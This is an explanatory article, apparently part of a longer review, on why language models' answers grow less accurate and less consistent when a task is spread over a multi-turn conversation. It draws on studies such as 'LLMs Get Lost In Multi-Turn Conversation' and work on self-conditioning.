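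Added text seems to make answers steadier when it clarifies something the prompt left open, such as the form of the reply or the boundary between two categories. Worked examples do this, and large sets of them work best in a mixed order. Near-miss passages and long histories make answers less steady because they give the model more possible answers or more material to choose from. Blank filler neither clarifies the prompt nor adds options, but it still lowers accuracy, so it probably makes a model less steady on questions it would otherwise nearly always get right.

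## Do answers vary more when a task is spread over a long conversation?

Models' results vary much more when a user reveals a task bit by bit than when the same information arrives in one message. Stronger models are hardly more consistent in such conversations than weaker ones. The extra variation appears even in conversations of only two messages, so length isn't the main cause.

### One instruction in several pieces

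The main evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) published a version with further checks at the ICLR conference. It won a best-paper award, according to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation*.

The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries or software commands, solve school mathematics problems, describe tables and summarize documents. One mathematics problem begins with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

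In four of the six tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation. It revealed at most one piece per turn (a turn is one message and the reply to it). The conversation ended when the model under test answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The model got credit for its best answer, so it had several chances in a conversation but only one when it received a single message.

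Each of 15 models attempted every instruction ten times at temperature 1 in three set-ups: the original instruction in one message, the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. The bulleted list separates the effect of rewording the instruction from the effect of spreading it over a conversation. Compared with the original, scores averaged 5% lower with the bulleted list and 39% lower in conversation. The small drop with the list is partly by design, because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions whose bulleted version scored below 80% of the original, but it still shows that the pieces contain what a model needs.

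### The best and worst runs

Laban and colleagues call a model's score in its best runs its aptitude, and the gap between its best and worst runs its unreliability. For each instruction, they take the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores:

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Averaging the published figures over the 15 models gives:

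| Set-up | Best runs (aptitude) | Worst runs | Gap (unreliability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 76 | 53 | 24 |
| Bulleted list | 75 | 49 | 26 |
| Conversation | 65 | 15 | 50 |

Compared with the original instruction, conversation lowered aptitude by about 15% and raised unreliability by 112%.

On pass-or-fail tasks, unreliability is roughly the rate at which repeated runs disagree. In the paper's worked example, an instruction that succeeds in six or seven of ten runs has a gap of the full 100 points. The measure therefore also depends on accuracy. Laban and colleagues attribute most of the lost performance to unreliability, but a task that used to succeed every time and now succeeds six times in ten has become both less accurate and less consistent. Still, in their results, the new failures are spread over many instructions, where another attempt may succeed, instead of recurring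 on a few.

A follow-up study allows a check on how much of the variation accuracy explains. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the four pass-or-fail tasks five times per instruction. Their reliability score is 1 minus the gap between the best and worst run, which on these tasks is exactly 1 minus the disagreement rate. The first figure in each cell is the measured disagreement rate. The second is a calculated rate. It shows how much disagreement to expect from the model's accuracy $P$ on each task if success rates on individual instructions follow a Beta$(P, 1-P)$ distribution, the pattern that Wang found on tests of mathematics and code:

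| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% / 22% | 46% / 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% / 16% | 53% / 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 11% / 10% | 44% / 42% |

(For GPT-5.2, the one-message figure is the average of the four tasks, because the average in the paper doesn't match them.)

Lower accuracy would explain nearly all of the extra disagreement for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, and about 70% of it for GPT-5.2. Results still differ from run to run on about half of the instructions, but whatever makes models fail more often in conversation could also explain most of that variation.

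### Stronger models lose their advantage

When the whole task was given in a single message, stronger models were much more reliable. The gap between best and worst runs was 49 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the task was spread over a conversation, their gaps were 56 and 50 points, and the gaps for all 15 models were between 44 and 63, with no clear trend. Some pairs of models from the same developer suggest a small benefit from size or price. The gap was 55 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5 more than for Pro, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were practically equal at 49 and 48.

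Models with similar gaps between their best and worst runs can still have very different scores, though. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59 in its best runs and 3 in its worst, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71 and 20. The gap can't be larger than the best score, so a weak model's gap has little room to grow. Gemini is far from dependable, but it is the better choice for someone who needs a good result every time.

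Lowering the temperature helped much less in conversation than with a single message. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the original instructions in one message. In conversation it stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. One different word in an early reply can change what the user reveals next and make two runs of the same task diverge.

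### Early guesses that stick

Laban and colleagues propose that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and build on them. If a user asks for a database query to find "large stores", the model may assume that "large" means high sales and write a full query. When the user later explains that "large" refers to the number of products, the model may patch its old query instead of starting again. The opening guess differs between runs, so the final answers differ too.

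In the code and mathematics tasks, models scored 31% on average when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when they first tried in the last fifth. This fits the explanation, but a vague opening might both invite an early guess and make the task harder. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) also found that models rarely decline to answer when they lack information, with most scoring only 0.2 to 0.4 on a measure of this. Warning models that the user might leave out details until later raised scores by only about 1%.

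Restating the whole task at the end of the same conversation is a better test. The model then has every piece in one message, as in the bulleted list, but its earlier attempts are still in view. In Laban and colleagues' tests on four tasks, the scores were:

| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list, no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Conversation | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Conversation, then the whole task restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
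| Conversation, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating the task recovered only about half of what the models had lost, so forgetting the user's earlier messages can't be the whole problem. The conversation itself, including the model's own failed attempts, seems to keep making answers worse even after the task is restated.

### Turns or tokens?

The conversations were short by current standards. All six tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most fitted within 8,000, far below the lengths at which long prompts usually cause problems.

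In another experiment, Laban and colleagues used 31 instructions with eight pieces each and grouped the pieces into one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45 to 56 for the same numbers of messages. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of messages hardly matters once there are two. The GPT-4o results suggest that it may matter somewhat, but 31 instructions are too few to be sure.

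Having several turns isn't enough to cause the problem either. The researchers also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate, two sentences at a time, and the translations scored about as well as when the whole document came at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the previous ones, whereas a new requirement can change an entire program. The damage seems to come from messages that force the model to revise what it has already written. (The translation results are averages, so they don't show whether the quality varied more between runs.)

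None of these comparisons holds the number of tokens exactly constant, because a conversation also contains the model's replies. Another experiment controls for length better by keeping the number of turns the same and changing only whether the earlier replies are right.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

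Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3 32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

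To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any loss of accuracy must come from the length of the conversation. This loss was smaller in larger models and almost vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters. When the researchers added errors, accuracy fell further in every model without reasoning, including the largest. Errors in a model's earlier replies make new errors more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that models are trained to continue a text in the way it has been going.

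Self-conditioning should make runs less alike, though Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy, not variation. Suppose a model gets 5% of turns wrong until its first mistake and 20% afterwards. Over 20 turns, it will make about 2.1 mistakes on average, and 36% of its runs will have none. A model with a constant error rate of 10.4% will make the same number on average, but only 11% of its runs will have none. The first model's mistakes are concentrated in the runs that went wrong early.

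According to the paper's text, scaling doesn't reduce self-conditioning, but according to a figure caption, scaling increases it. The stronger claim is hard to judge because a larger model is more accurate with a clean history, so its accuracy has more room to drop.

Reasoning did remove the effect. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training by trial and error may have taught these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or they may work out each turn from scratch because their software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The second explanation seems to conflict with the paper's scoring rule, which checks the change from the previous total. A model that ignored a false total and added everything up again would get the turn wrong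 under that rule.

Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked better. This is possible in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In a real conversation, the model would no longer see a requirement given at the start.

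In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were about as unreliable in conversation as the other models, with unreliability scores of 50 and 51. The type of mistake may explain why reasoning didn't help. A model can avoid copying an arithmetic slip by calculating carefully, but a model that has misread the task may reason carefully from the wrong assumption. The reasoning models also wrote replies about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

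How often self-conditioning occurs in practice is also uncertain. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed action simply because it can't produce a better one.

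### Are the simulated users to blame?

Liu and colleagues object that the simulated users are too passive. When the model guesses wrongly, the user usually adds the next detail without mentioning the mistake, and the model may take this as approval. They also argue that guessing is reasonable, since developers train models to be helpful and most people prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions.

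Passive users probably contribute to the result, but errors by the model playing the user don't explain it. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations and found errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. Scores also fell on two tasks that needed no simulated user. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 54.6 to 28.6 on table descriptions and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries.

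Neither Laban and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested the models with real people, who could be easier or harder to deal with than simulated users. They might correct a wrong guess straight away, but they may also leave things out. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. The simulated users in their own experiments always had every detail available to reveal.

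Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify what the user wants. That is true of the first message, but the user has normally supplied all the information by the last one, and models do well when they get the same information as a list. Liu and colleagues cite a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% at every model size, but in the table they draw on, models keep roughly 60% of their performance.

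Training results contradict the claim more directly. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to behave in conversation as they do when given the whole task at once. The training closed most of the gap between the two settings, although the tests had only about 100 instructions per task.

### Newer models and fresh starts

Newer models have improved a little on average. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an undated news report, Laban's team found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python tasks, where some models lost only 10–20%. The report gives no figures for variation between runs.

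GPT-5.2 did much worse in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Its accuracy on Python tasks fell from 83% to 39%, and its average in conversation was 48.5%, below the 53.6% of the older GPT-4o-mini. The two results are hard to reconcile, but differences in the simulated conversations or the models' settings may explain them. Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces of each task in a logical order, so a confusing order can't explain GPT-5.2's poor performance.

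When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to combine everything they have told it into one instruction, then paste that into a new chat. The bulleted-list results suggest this should restore most of the lost consistency, since unreliability with the lists was almost as low as with the original instruction. But those lists were complete, and a model writing its own summary may leave something out or include one of its wrong guesses.

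Liu and colleagues tested something closer to this advice. A second model rewrote the conversation as a single request, and the model under test saw only that request. This recovered about 60% of the accuracy the three models had lost. Consistency recovered less. GPT-5.2's disagreement rate fell from 53% to 37%, compared with 9% when it had the original instructions. The rewriting model also had guidelines drawn from five solved examples of each task, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. A user who still has the original requirements would therefore do better to write them out in a new chat than to rely on the model's summary.
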